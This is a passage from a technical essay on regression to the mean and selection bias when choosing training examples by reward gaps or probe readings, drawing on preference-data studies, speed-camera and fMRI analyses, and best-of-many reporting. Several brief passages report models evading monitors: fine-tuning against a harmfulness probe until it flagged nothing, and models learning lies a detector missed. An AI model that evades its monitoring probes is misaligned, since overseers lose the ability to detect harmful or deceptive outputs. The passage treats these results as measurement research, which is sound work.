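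Huang and colleagues replaced each gap with its absolute value before subtracting. The pair's score then fell to 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. They also had GPT-4 judge the top 10% of pairs under each formula again. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels considerably more often for the pairs that the revised formula selected.

The revision also discards pairs that the language model gets confidently wrong, which are the ones it could learn the most from, because a pair with gaps of 6.2 and −5.5 scores 0.7 whichever model is wrong. A developer who ranks examples by the gap between a probe's reading and the model's stated answer faces the same tradeoff, since confident contradictions include both the most useful examples and the worst measurement errors.

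Huang and colleagues used the revised formula to select the top 40% of their pairs, about 24,000. Length-controlled win rates were 2.5 percentage points higher than with a random 40% for a Llama model, and 6.2 points higher for a Gemma model. Selecting by either kind of gap alone also gave higher win rates than random selection, but the improvement was smaller.

They also proved that always training on the pairs with the largest distance takes fewer than half as many steps as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof uses the true rewards and the original distance instead of the revised one, so it supports choosing extreme true gaps but doesn't cover extreme measured ones.

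### Scoring pairs with models that have not seen them

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, dropped the pairs that were hardest to learn. They measured difficulty by the DPO loss on pairs that the scoring model had not trained on:

validation loss = −log σ(implicit gap)

The loss is 0.13 for an implicit gap of 2, 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 2.13 for a gap of −2. Keeping low-loss pairs therefore means keeping those with large implicit gaps. Qi and colleagues did the reverse and used the large-gap method for comparison.

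The scoring works by cross-fitting:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves.
2. Train one model with DPO on each half.
3. Score every pair with the model trained on the other half.
4. Repeat with new splits until there are six models and three scores per pair.
5. Average the three scores and rank the pairs.

The split matters because a model can partly memorize its training pairs. If a pair's labels are reversed, a model trained on it learns to widen the gap in the wrong direction, which lowers the loss and makes the pair look easier than it is. A model trained on the other half wasn't trained on that label, so the error can't improve that pair's score.

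The winner's curse remains after cross-fitting, because the average of three losses still includes error that would change if the random splits were redrawn. The average loss of the chosen pairs therefore understates their difficulty. Gao and colleagues didn't need to correct for this, because they judged success by the trained model's answers to separate prompts.

Errors that all six models share also remain, such as those that come from their common base model and labelling process. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this limit of data splitting with their dose example.

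A probe developer needs the same precaution if the candidate pool contains the labelled examples that trained the probe. The developer can split those examples in half, train one probe on each half, and use it to score the other half, so that no probe scores an example it was trained on.

Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, instead of using ordinary DPO on all the pairs, raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and a Llama model's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The models trained on that half also tended to write longer answers, and their raw win rates rose even more.

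Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly correct but exceed the model's capacity. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of another dataset, performance did not recover. Reversing every label helps only if most of them were wrong, so this test can't rule out a sizable minority of wrong labels. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the Mistral model's win rate from 15.1% to 15.4%, but this correction depends on the reward model's accuracy.

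The results for models of different sizes are better evidence. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Wrong labels alone would not obviously become more useful to a larger model.

### Earlier lessons from high-loss examples

Researchers working on classifiers had met similar problems. Some methods trained preferentially on the examples with the highest loss, where the model seemed to have the most to learn. But *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) explains that high-loss examples can be mislabelled or ambiguous instead of informative. If a model gives the right class a probability of 99%, an incorrect label has a probability of at most 1% and a loss of at least 4.6. A correctly labelled but hard image, where the model gives the right class a probability of 50%, has a loss of only 0.69.

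In active learning, people label the examples that a model is expected to learn most from, often those it is least certain about. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods tended to select whole groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required outside knowledge or reading text in the image. Active learning became more efficient when the pool contained fewer of these questions. The models may well have been uncertain about them, so the methods could have failed even if uncertainty was measured accurately.

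*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) proposed scoring images by the size of the gradient they produce, averaged over several randomly initialized networks before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that selecting images by this score worked no better than removing images at random. The score correlated strongly with the overall magnitude of the image's input values, and selecting by that magnitude also failed. Averaging over networks reduces the error that varies with the random initialization, but it doesn't make a score useful if the score mostly measures something else. Kirsch also found a bug in the 2021 software for restoring saved models. Gradient scores from later in training were informative, and Kirsch reproduced the results for another of the 2021 paper's scores, which measures prediction error after 20 passes through the data.

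RHO-LOSS, the method in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, deals with bad labels by subtracting the loss that training can't remove:

score = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained on held-out data

The second term is called the irreducible loss. These invented figures show what the subtraction does:

| Example | Current loss | Irreducible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
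| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabelled | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

RHO-LOSS ranks examples by the current model's loss minus the loss of a model trained on holdout data. Neither model can predict a wrong label, so most of the mislabelled example's loss cancels, and it falls below the learnable example instead of ranking first as it would by current loss alone. The score is still a difference between two imperfect measurements, so it keeps any errors the two models don't share.

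Researchers have since extended the idea to other kinds of training. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies it to the past experience that a reinforcement learning system trains on, and notes that the irreducible loss becomes more accurate as the held-out set grows. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapts it to language models, where compute is a difficulty because the original method has to run the main model on a large batch of candidates at every step to select a small one.

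### Why the recommendations differ

The table compares four of the preference studies. All four used UltraFeedback or new responses to its prompts, but their base models and judges differed, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Score | Pairs kept | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | Explicit and implicit gaps combined | Highest 10% | 19.5%, compared with 12.3% for a random 10% |
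| Qi and colleagues | Implicit gap | Lowest 10% | 18.4%, compared with 17.5% for a random 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of explicit gap minus size of implicit gap | Highest 40% | 2.5 and 6.2 points above a random 40% |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on unseen pairs | Lowest 50% | 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for all pairs |

RHO-LOSS suggests how the advice of Huang and colleagues and that of Gao and colleagues can both be right. If a pair has a small implicit gap in the model about to be trained, the model has not learned the preference yet, which is a reason to include the pair. But a small gap in a model already trained on similar data means the preference is hard to learn from that data, and this is a reason to leave the pair out. The formulas are nearly the same, but what the gap means depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already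 had preference training, so their low-gap pairs may include many that are mislabelled or too hard.

Explicit gaps have a separate advantage, which is that a pair with a large gap is more likely to be labeled correctly. Suppose the running example is a pool of preference pairs whose average gap is zero, with a reliability of 0.5. Half of the pairs with a measured gap near zero have the wrong label, compared with 16% at a measured gap of 1 and 0.4% at 2.67. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so a measured gap that is twice the true gap does no direct harm as long as its sign is right. Selecting pairs with large gaps can therefore improve training even though the selected gaps are exaggerated.

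Correct labels can't be the whole explanation, because selecting pairs with large gaps also worked best when Wibisono and colleagues treated the reward model as an oracle. Model size probably also matters. The advantage of large gaps in the Wibisono study was greatest for smaller models, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of the hard pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also concludes that selection needs to adapt to the model, and combines two scores that take little compute so that their different errors partly cancel.

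*When Data is the Algorithm* reports a strong correlation between reward gaps and prompt quality, so ranking by gap may partly mean ranking by prompt quality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, separated the spread of the scores for a prompt's responses from their average. They took the third of UltraFeedback with the largest spread as one group and split the rest into groups by average score. With SimPO and a Llama model, training on the high-scoring group with a small spread gave a win rate of 25.2%. Training on the group with the largest spread gave 4.2%, slightly less than training on a random third (4.9%).

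The low-scoring group with a small spread did hardly better, at 5.2%, so that result is not strong evidence for small gaps. In this experiment, good responses mattered more than similar ones. The pattern was also weaker when Lee and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO, with all the groups scoring between 6.7% and 7.2%.

The evidence for choosing large explicit gaps is stronger than the evidence for choosing small implicit ones, because it includes comparisons of large and small gaps under the same score. But most of these studies kept 10% to 50% of their data, which is far less strict than choosing the top 1%.

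### When the rejected response is too bad

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter form of selection. It varied the number of responses sampled per prompt, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and trained with DPO. The middle column below shows how far below the mean the lowest score would be on average if scores were normally distributed.

| Responses per prompt | Lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Length-controlled win rate |
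|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

The win rate first rose slightly and then fell. When the researchers instead used a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate reached 49.1%. This agrees with the table, where the best result comes from 20 responses, the lowest of which scores about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

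Measurement error could cause such a decline, but only if it is in the tail, like the misread candidates in the earlier example. In the normal model, the true difference between the best and the worst response keeps growing with the number of samples. Suppose instead that the reward model badly underrates one good response in 200. A sample of 5 contains such a response 2.5% of the time, but a sample of 400 contains one 87% of the time, so the rejected response would often be a good one.

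However, Xiao and colleagues found that extreme preferred responses did no harm. If the reward model made equally large errors in both directions, the highest-scoring of 400 responses would often be overrated, and training on it should hurt performance too. To fit the results, the errors would have to mostly underrate responses.

Xiao and colleagues blame saturation and overfitting instead. The model quickly learns to tell a terrible response from a good one, and then learns little more from the pair. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes how such pairs arise. As the researchers raised the minimum difference in ratings from 1 to 5, the average rating of the preferred responses stayed at about 6, while that of the rejected ones fell from 3.7 to 0.9. The number of pairs also fell, from 148,764 to 1,815, so raising the minimum changes the amount of data as well as the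 gap.

Training for too long on clearly separated pairs can also damage a model. *Less is More* trained models on large-gap pairs with an unusually small β, which lets them drift further from the reference model. These models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 percentage points. The log-probability of both the preferred and rejected responses dropped. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented the problem, which suggests that the training settings caused it.

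*ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a similar failure when its training method gave full weight to nearly all pairs, including those the model already separated most clearly. On a dataset with mostly small gaps, raising the cut-off for full weight to the 99.9th percentile caused a sharp decline and repetitive text. On a dataset with larger gaps, lowering the cut-off to the 95th percentile made the results worse, so the best cut-off depends on the data.

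Saturation is therefore the more likely explanation for the decline that Xiao and colleagues found, though one-sided error could contribute. Grading a random sample of the lowest-scored responses could test this. If nearly all are as bad as their scores suggest, the reward model's errors are not the cause.

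## Before-and-after comparisons on the chosen examples

Most of the studies so far evaluated a selection of examples by testing the trained model on separate prompts. It takes less work to measure the chosen examples again after training to see whether their gaps have shrunk. This check suits gaps that training should close, such as the difference between a probe's reading and the model's stated answer, or between a training response and the one the model would write itself. But gaps chosen for being large can shrink even if training has no effect.

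### An improvement that training did not cause

In the running example, the chosen 1,000 have an average measured gap of 2.67 and an average true gap of 1.33. If training changes nothing and the error in the second measurement is independent of the error in the first, the new measured average is 1.33, and the developer sees a 50% fall.

Now suppose that training removes 20% of every true gap. The average true gap drops to 1.07, and so does the new measured average. Going from 2.67 to 1.07 is a fall of 60%, three times the real improvement. If the reliability is ρ and training removes a share c of the true gaps, the comparison reports a fall of

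1 − ρ(1 − c)

with all gaps measured from the pool mean. The less reliable the probe, the better the training looks. With the same real improvement of 20%, the reported fall is 36% at a reliability of 0.8 and 84% at 0.2. At a reliability of 0.5, even training that made the true gaps 50% larger would appear to shrink them by 25%.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same error in neuroscience. Researchers record a population of neurons before and after some manipulation and find no overall change. When they then group the neurons by their initial activity, the quiet neurons seem to have become more active and the active ones less active.

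### Why a repeat reading can miss the problem

Running the probe twice on the untrained model cannot detect regression to the mean if the texts are fixed, because the readings repeat exactly. A developer who relies on this test may wrongly conclude that there is no regression.

Training changes the model's parameters, so the same text now produces different activations, and the same probe can make different errors on them. Write s for the correlation between a text's frozen error before and after training. If s is 1, the errors stay as they were. If s is 0, training has redrawn them completely. Suppose all the error in the running example is frozen, its variance stays the same and training has no effect on the true gaps. The chosen examples then average

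1.33 + s × 1.33

after training. With s at 0.5, this is 2.00, a fall of 25% that did not show up in the repeat reading.

No study appears to have measured s for individual examples, but several have tested whether a probe trained on one version of a model still works on another. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant) from one set of activations to the other restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the model had mostly rearranged the information. Fitting the map required no labels. Such a map might also restore much of a probe's original error, which would reduce the regression. But it could hide a real effect of training if that effect moved every text in the same direction.

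Other results suggest that probes are more durable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers probes for harmful requests and models trained on another model's outputs. It also cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman, in which probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models represent a text's authorship, probes on the tokens of the text itself changed little with post-training, while probes at the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially. A gap averaged over a response's tokens may therefore regress less after training than one measured just before the answer.

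However, accuracy is only indirect evidence about s, because a probe that classifies 90% of texts correctly both before and after training may misclassify the same 10% each time or a different 10%.

Training can also shift every reading at once. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model against a fixed probe for harmful text lowered the probe's average score for harmful and benign responses alike, until it no longer flagged any harmful ones. The two kinds of response remained separable, and a newly trained probe would have told them apart. That fine-tuning directly rewarded low scores, whereas training on probe-selected examples does not. A developer can detect such a shift by also measuring unselected examples from the pool, because their readings should move by a similar amount. If the gap is the difference between two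 readings by the same probe, a uniform shift cancels out.

### What each control removes

The developer can control for different parts of the error by sampling new responses before training, measuring with a second probe, or training another copy of the model for equally long on data that should not affect the property (placebo training).

The comparison uses the earlier split, in which the average measured gap of 2.67 consists of 1.33 of true gap, 0.53 of frozen error and 0.80 of redrawn error. It assumes that training removes 20% of the true gap, or 0.27, and that both real and placebo training redraw half of the frozen error. As before, half of the frozen error is common to both probes. Every measurement after the first uses new responses.

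| Baseline for the chosen 1,000 | Baseline average | Average after real training | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 (50%) |
| New responses, same probe | 1.87 | 1.33 | 0.53 (29%) |
| New responses, second probe | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 (25%) |
| Placebo-trained model, same probe | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.27 (17%) |
| Placebo-trained model, second probe | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.27 (18%) |
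| Independent human grading | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.27 (20%) |

These figures are reasoning from the model, not experimental results. No published study appears to have tested the controls on probe-selected examples.

New responses remove only the redrawn error from the baseline. Some of the frozen error then disappears during training and looks like improvement.

If the developer uses a second probe both before and after training, errors specific to the first probe no longer affect the comparison, but errors that both probes share still do.

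Placebo training is the only one of the three that accounts for errors redrawn by training itself. In the table it gives the correct absolute fall of 0.27, but the percentage fall is slightly too low because the baseline still contains frozen error. Its weakness is that it assumes both kinds of training disturb the probe equally. If real training redrew all of the frozen error and placebo training only half, the apparent fall would be 0.53, twice the real one. This could plausibly happen, because training aimed at truthfulness probably changes the activations that a truthfulness probe reads more than training on formatting does, for example. Placebo data may also affect the property being measured.

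In the closest published test, *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted a model to a task by adding learned vectors to the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. A probe trained with the original prompt had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.77 and 0.83 on activations from that prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after adaptation. Padding of the same length as the learned vectors lowered the probe's score in a similar way. Without the padding as a control, the whole drop could have looked like an effect of what the model had learned.

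Developers can also check the original probe on labelled texts after training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes for the unmodified model's beliefs on 1,600 statements, then scores the same probes on the activations of each fine-tuned version. This check can show that a probe has stopped working, but a probe with unchanged overall accuracy can still make new errors on the chosen examples.

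### Roads chosen for their accident counts

Road-safety engineers have long faced this problem because authorities tend to install speed cameras and other measures where many accidents have happened. In data from Ontario, 374 one-kilometre stretches of highway each had four accidents in one year. The following year they averaged 2.36, a fall of 41%, although the average for all stretches rose slightly. Repairs and stricter policing could explain only a small part of the fall.

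A longer record makes the selection more reliable. On stretches of rural road in Israel chosen for having at least one accident in a single year, accidents fell by 40% the next year. They fell by 14% on stretches chosen for averaging at least one a year over six years. Chance affects a road's accident count anew each year, so it acts like error that is redrawn with each measurement.

The researchers who analysed the Ontario data estimated the regression from the counts alone. If N(k) stretches had k accidents in the first year, the expected number per stretch in the second is

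(k + 1) · N(k + 1) / N(k)

Accident counts are usually modeled with the Poisson distribution. Under this model, if a stretch of road has a long-run average of m accidents, (k + 1) times the probability of k + 1 accidents equals m times the probability of k. Summing over all stretches gives an estimate of the average m among those that had k accidents: (k + 1) times the number of stretches with k + 1 accidents, divided by the number with k. In Ontario, 374 stretches had four accidents and 160 had five, so the estimate for those with four is 5 × 160 / 374 = 2.14, close to the actual 2.36. Tweedie's formula is the equivalent for measurements with normal errors.

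The researchers also compared the correction with a controlled study, which had found that yellow markings on the approaches to British roundabouts reduced the relevant accidents by 57%. Simple before-and-after comparisons of the treated sites alone gave reductions of 64% to 76%, depending on the minimum number of earlier accidents required for a site to be included. The corrected figures were 52% to 63%.

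The more general empirical Bayes method also uses what engineers know about similar sites. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, explain that it corrects for regression and gives more precise estimates than a site's own two or three years of data. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures*, estimate the expected number of accidents before treatment as

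α × predicted + (1 − α) × observed, where α = 1 / (1 + predicted/K)

The prediction comes from the road's traffic, length and junctions, and a smaller K means that similar roads differ more in their underlying risk. The estimate is a weighted average, like Kelley's formula, and 1 − α is the reliability of the observed count. If the prediction is 4 accidents, a site has had 10, and K is 1.9, the value in one of the paper's models, the estimate is 8.1. If the site then has 6 accidents in an equally long period after treatment, the fall is 40% by the simple comparison and 26% by the corrected one.

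Mountain and colleagues applied the method to 79 speed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit and divided the change in accidents into four parts:

| Change at camera sites | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | −20% | −24% |
| Regression to the mean | −3% | −10% |
| National trend | +5% | −4% |
| Traffic moving to other roads | −6% | −5% |
| Slower or otherwise safer driving | −17% | −6% |

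The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. Regression to the mean accounted for almost half of the fall in fatal and serious accidents but only a small part of the fall in all injury accidents. Fatal and serious accidents are rarer, so their counts are a noisier measure of a site's danger, just as gaps measured by a probe are noisier when the probe is less reliable. The estimated effect of the cameras on fatal and serious accidents was an 11% reduction, with a 95% interval from a 26% reduction to a 6% increase.

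Allsop's *The effectiveness of speed cameras* reviews an analysis of 216 urban sites in which regression to the mean mattered even more. At sites with mobile cameras, fatal and serious collisions fell by 51.6% after allowing for the trend, but by only 17.6% after also allowing for regression. At sites with fixed cameras, the falls were 38.9% and 23.5%.

However, these corrections depend on which average the sites would have returned to. The analysis used the average for typical urban roads, but the authorities had chosen sites with a history of speed-related collisions, which probably had a higher long-run average. Allsop therefore thinks the analysis probably overestimated regression and underestimated the cameras' effect. A developer has the same difficulty when medical and legal texts have different average gaps and it is unclear which average a chosen example's gap should shrink towards.

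Older records that played no part in choosing the sites can be used as a check. In four areas, the camera sites had 910 fatal or serious cases in the three baseline years, but only 757 in the three years before that. Since national figures were falling by about 3.5% a year, the sites should have had around 680 in the baseline years. Allsop warns that the areas were not representative, but a surplus is what we would expect if sites were chosen because of a temporary peak. A developer could run the same check on an earlier set of sampled responses that played no part in choosing the examples.

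Real effects can remain after correcting for regression to the mean. For example, Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) attributes a 36% reduction in casualties to mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York after accounting for this regression and for trend.

According to Transport Scotland, the ideal baseline is a three-year period that begins after the decision to install a camera. Authorities rarely use one, presumably because few want to leave a dangerous road untreated for three years. A developer can measure the chosen examples again before training with almost no effort, although a probe may make the same errors again.

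### Brain regions chosen and measured on the same data

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers often search for the voxels that respond most strongly to a task and then analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call it "double dipping" to use the same data for both steps when the selection can influence the result. Of 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 did this at least once, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The main claims of these papers could still be right, since some did not depend on the affected analysis and the distortion may have been small in others.

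In one demonstration, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the rest. The classifier appeared to identify both the task and the category of object with more than 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category was still about 75%.

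The classifier's training and test data were separate throughout, but in the first version the test data had influenced the choice of voxels. A developer makes the same mistake by choosing 1,000 examples for their large measured gaps and only then setting 200 of them aside as a test set. Those 200 are new to the trained model, but their baseline gaps contain as much measurement error from the selection as those of the other 800.

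Selecting data by one comparison can also distort a related one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by the difference between A and D, properly correcting for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the same data. The comparison falsely showed more activity in A in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about 5 for a valid test, because voxels with positive errors in A were more likely to be included. Similarly, choosing examples by a probe's reading minus the model's stated probability favours examples that the probe overrates, so a later fall in the probe's reading is suspect even when that reading is considered alone.

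A larger dispute concerned correlations between brain activity and personality. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations seemed too high to be possible. Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measure has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75, even if the underlying traits correlate perfectly. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their results and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had chosen voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation from the same data. In a simulation with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this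 procedure produced correlations of about 0.8.

The replies disagreed mainly about how much the inflation mattered. Lieberman and colleagues argued that the correlations only illustrated findings that had already passed a valid significance test, and that nobody meant them as estimates of strength. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that they were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. This matches the earlier result that inflation is worst when power is low and the threshold is strict.

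Vul and colleagues' *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) points out that every side accepted that the correlations were inflated, and quotes papers that presented them as evidence of unusually strong relationships. The only reanalysis known at the time reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, so the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%. It was unknown how much other correlations would shrink.

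Vul and colleagues recommended choosing voxels using half of the scanning runs and measuring the correlation on the other half. In their reply, they conceded that this may not be strict enough, because both halves come from the same people, and that separate groups may be necessary. Using a probe to measure new responses to the same prompts has a similar limitation.

### Evaluation designs from most to least biased

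The table assumes that training has no real effect but redraws half of the frozen error, with the same variances as before.

| What the developer measures before and after training | Apparent fall due to selection | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the chosen examples | 40% | The model may have memorized them |
| Same probe on new examples chosen for large gaps | 40% | The test set covers only extreme cases |
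| Same probe on new, unselected examples | None | The probe's errors can change or count as success |
| Behaviour on unselected held-out prompts | None | The judge can make mistakes |

A test set chosen for extreme gaps avoids memorization but is fully subject to regression to the mean, since its gaps were also chosen for being large. A developer might still want one because average prompts may leave little room for improvement. Measuring behaviour instead of the gap does not always solve the problem. If the gap includes the model's own sampled answer, the set will contain prompts that the model happened to get wrong once, and it will get some of them right the next time without any training. To avoid this, the developer can choose the prompts using one set of answers and take the baseline from another.

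Measuring unselected examples with the same probe avoids regression to the mean but still relies on the probe. If training changes the activations so that the probe registers progress that hasn't occurred, the result will look good on new examples too. This happened in a severe form in the lie-detector experiments described earlier, where models learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

A small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B had a milder outcome. A researcher trained a linear probe to detect deception in role-playing conversations, then fine-tuned the model to make deception easier for the probe to detect. The researcher added a penalty to keep the model's output close to the original, because in earlier attempts without it the model soon stopped writing coherent text. The probe became more accurate on held-out role-playing examples but less accurate on deception elicited in other ways,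 including types it had previously detected well.

Letting the fine-tuning change fewer parameters recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Regression to the mean can't explain the gain on the held-back examples, because nobody had chosen them for extreme scores. The gain was real for that kind of text but misleading as a measure of deception detection in general. The researcher tested only one model. A reader suggested fine-tuning it towards a random direction for comparison, which would have helped show how much of the change depended on the original probe.

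The most trustworthy design compares two copies of a model, one trained on the chosen 1,000 examples and the other trained for the same length of time on 1,000 random candidates from the same pool. The developer then counts, for instance, how many of each copy's answers to unselected held-out prompts are truthful. Errors in the measured gaps affect which texts the first copy learns from, but they do not enter this count. A noisier probe picks less useful examples, so the first copy improves less and the comparison correctly shows a smaller gain.

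If the probe is completely useless, the expected difference between the copies is zero, apart from side effects of whatever the probe does respond to, such as length. For the same probe, the before-and-after comparison with fresh error would show a 100% fall. Variation between training runs makes the comparison between the copies less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the developer doesn't report only the best of several runs.

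A developer might choose 1,000 examples, train on a random 500 and use the other 500 as a control. Both halves start with the same average error, so if training disturbs the probe's errors equally in both, regression to the mean cancels when the developer compares them. But a model trained on 500 examples usually gets better at similar ones too, so the comparison understates the effect of training. Suppose the true gaps average 1.33 and shrink by 20% in the trained half and 15% in the control half. Training has reduced the gaps by 0.27 and 0.20, but the difference between the halves is only 0.07. If the control half improved as much as the trained half, the difference would be zero even though training had worked.

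Speed cameras have the same effect on nearby roads. Allsop cites research in which drivers who slowed down where they knew there were cameras said they also slowed down on similar roads elsewhere. Comparing camera sites with those roads would make the cameras look less effective than they are. A better comparison for the left-out 500 is with the same 500 examples in a placebo-trained copy of the model, which has not learned from the other half.

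## Gains reported for the best run, probe or threshold

Comparing two trained copies of a model on unselected prompts keeps the chosen examples' regression to the mean out of the result, but it doesn't correct the bias from reporting only the best of many runs. Teams often try several probes, layers, cut-offs and random seeds, then publish the highest score. That score is too high on average, and would be even if the team had picked every training example at random.

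### The best of K equally good results

Suppose a team evaluates K configurations that are all equally good, and each score is the true accuracy plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The best score then averages

true accuracy + κ_K · σ, where κ_K = K ∫ z · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The integral weights each value z by the chance that one error lands there and the other K − 1 errors all fall below it. The factor K appears because any of the K scores can be the highest.

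If a team tests 16 configurations on 200 items and each configuration has a true accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, κ₁₆, is 1.77, so the best score averages 75.7%. If the original model is also 70% accurate, the team reports an average gain of 5.7 points even though training did not change accuracy.

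Teams usually run every configuration on the same items, which reduces the problem. If the 200 items happen to be hard, all the scores fall together, including the original model's. This shared error cancels out of the reported gain and doesn't affect which configuration wins. The remaining error depends on how often one configuration is right and another wrong on the same item. If this happens on 20% of the items, the individual part of each score's error has a standard deviation of √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points, and the best score overstates the gain by about 4 points.

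| Configurations tried | κ | Overstatement with independent errors | Overstatement on shared items, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points | 5.6 points |

When the runs differ in true accuracy, part of the best run's lead is real. Suppose the 16 runs use the same method with different random seeds, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. With the shared items above, the best run measures 5.3 points above the average run, and 2.4 of those points are real. A team that releases this model and reports the measured lead overstates it by 2.9 points. If the team instead credits the lead to its method of choosing data, it overstates the method's benefit by the full 5.3 points, because a new run with another seed would on average be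 no better than the average run.

The comparison with random selection is also biased if researchers tune only the probe-based method. Comparing the best of 16 probe-selected runs with a single run on random examples gives the probe an advantage unrelated to the data selected. If both methods get 16 runs, picking the best run overstates both results by the same amount, as long as their scores vary equally. For runs that differ only in their seed, it is simpler to report the average.

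### Layers and checkpoints

Researchers may try many probes before choosing the best. For *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. They kept the best probe from each dataset, judged by AUROC on one evaluation set, and ran further tests on those six.

However, neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so trying 80 layers amounts to fewer than 80 independent tries. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for probes trained at 12 layers per model, the highest accuracy at any layer was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points above the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task. A team can avoid even this small inflation by choosing the layer through cross-validation within the probe's training data, as in *Probing and Steering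 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

Teams often save copies of a model during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found that the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. Over 60 runs on mathematics, however, picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 310 validation examples gained only 0.01 points on separate test items compared with keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Picking the one with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last.

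### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (October 2026) measured this kind of bias in the most detail, though they selected instructions rather than training examples and used no probes. A Qwen model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores each version on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. This process usually repeats for 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

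Their model of the selection has three terms:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

All the versions in a generation have the same shared error, because the system compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. Write s² for the variance of the true gains within a generation and e² for that of the individual errors. The winner's measured lead over the generation's average is then κ_K · √(s² + e²) on average, and the share of it that is real is

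s² / (s² + e²)

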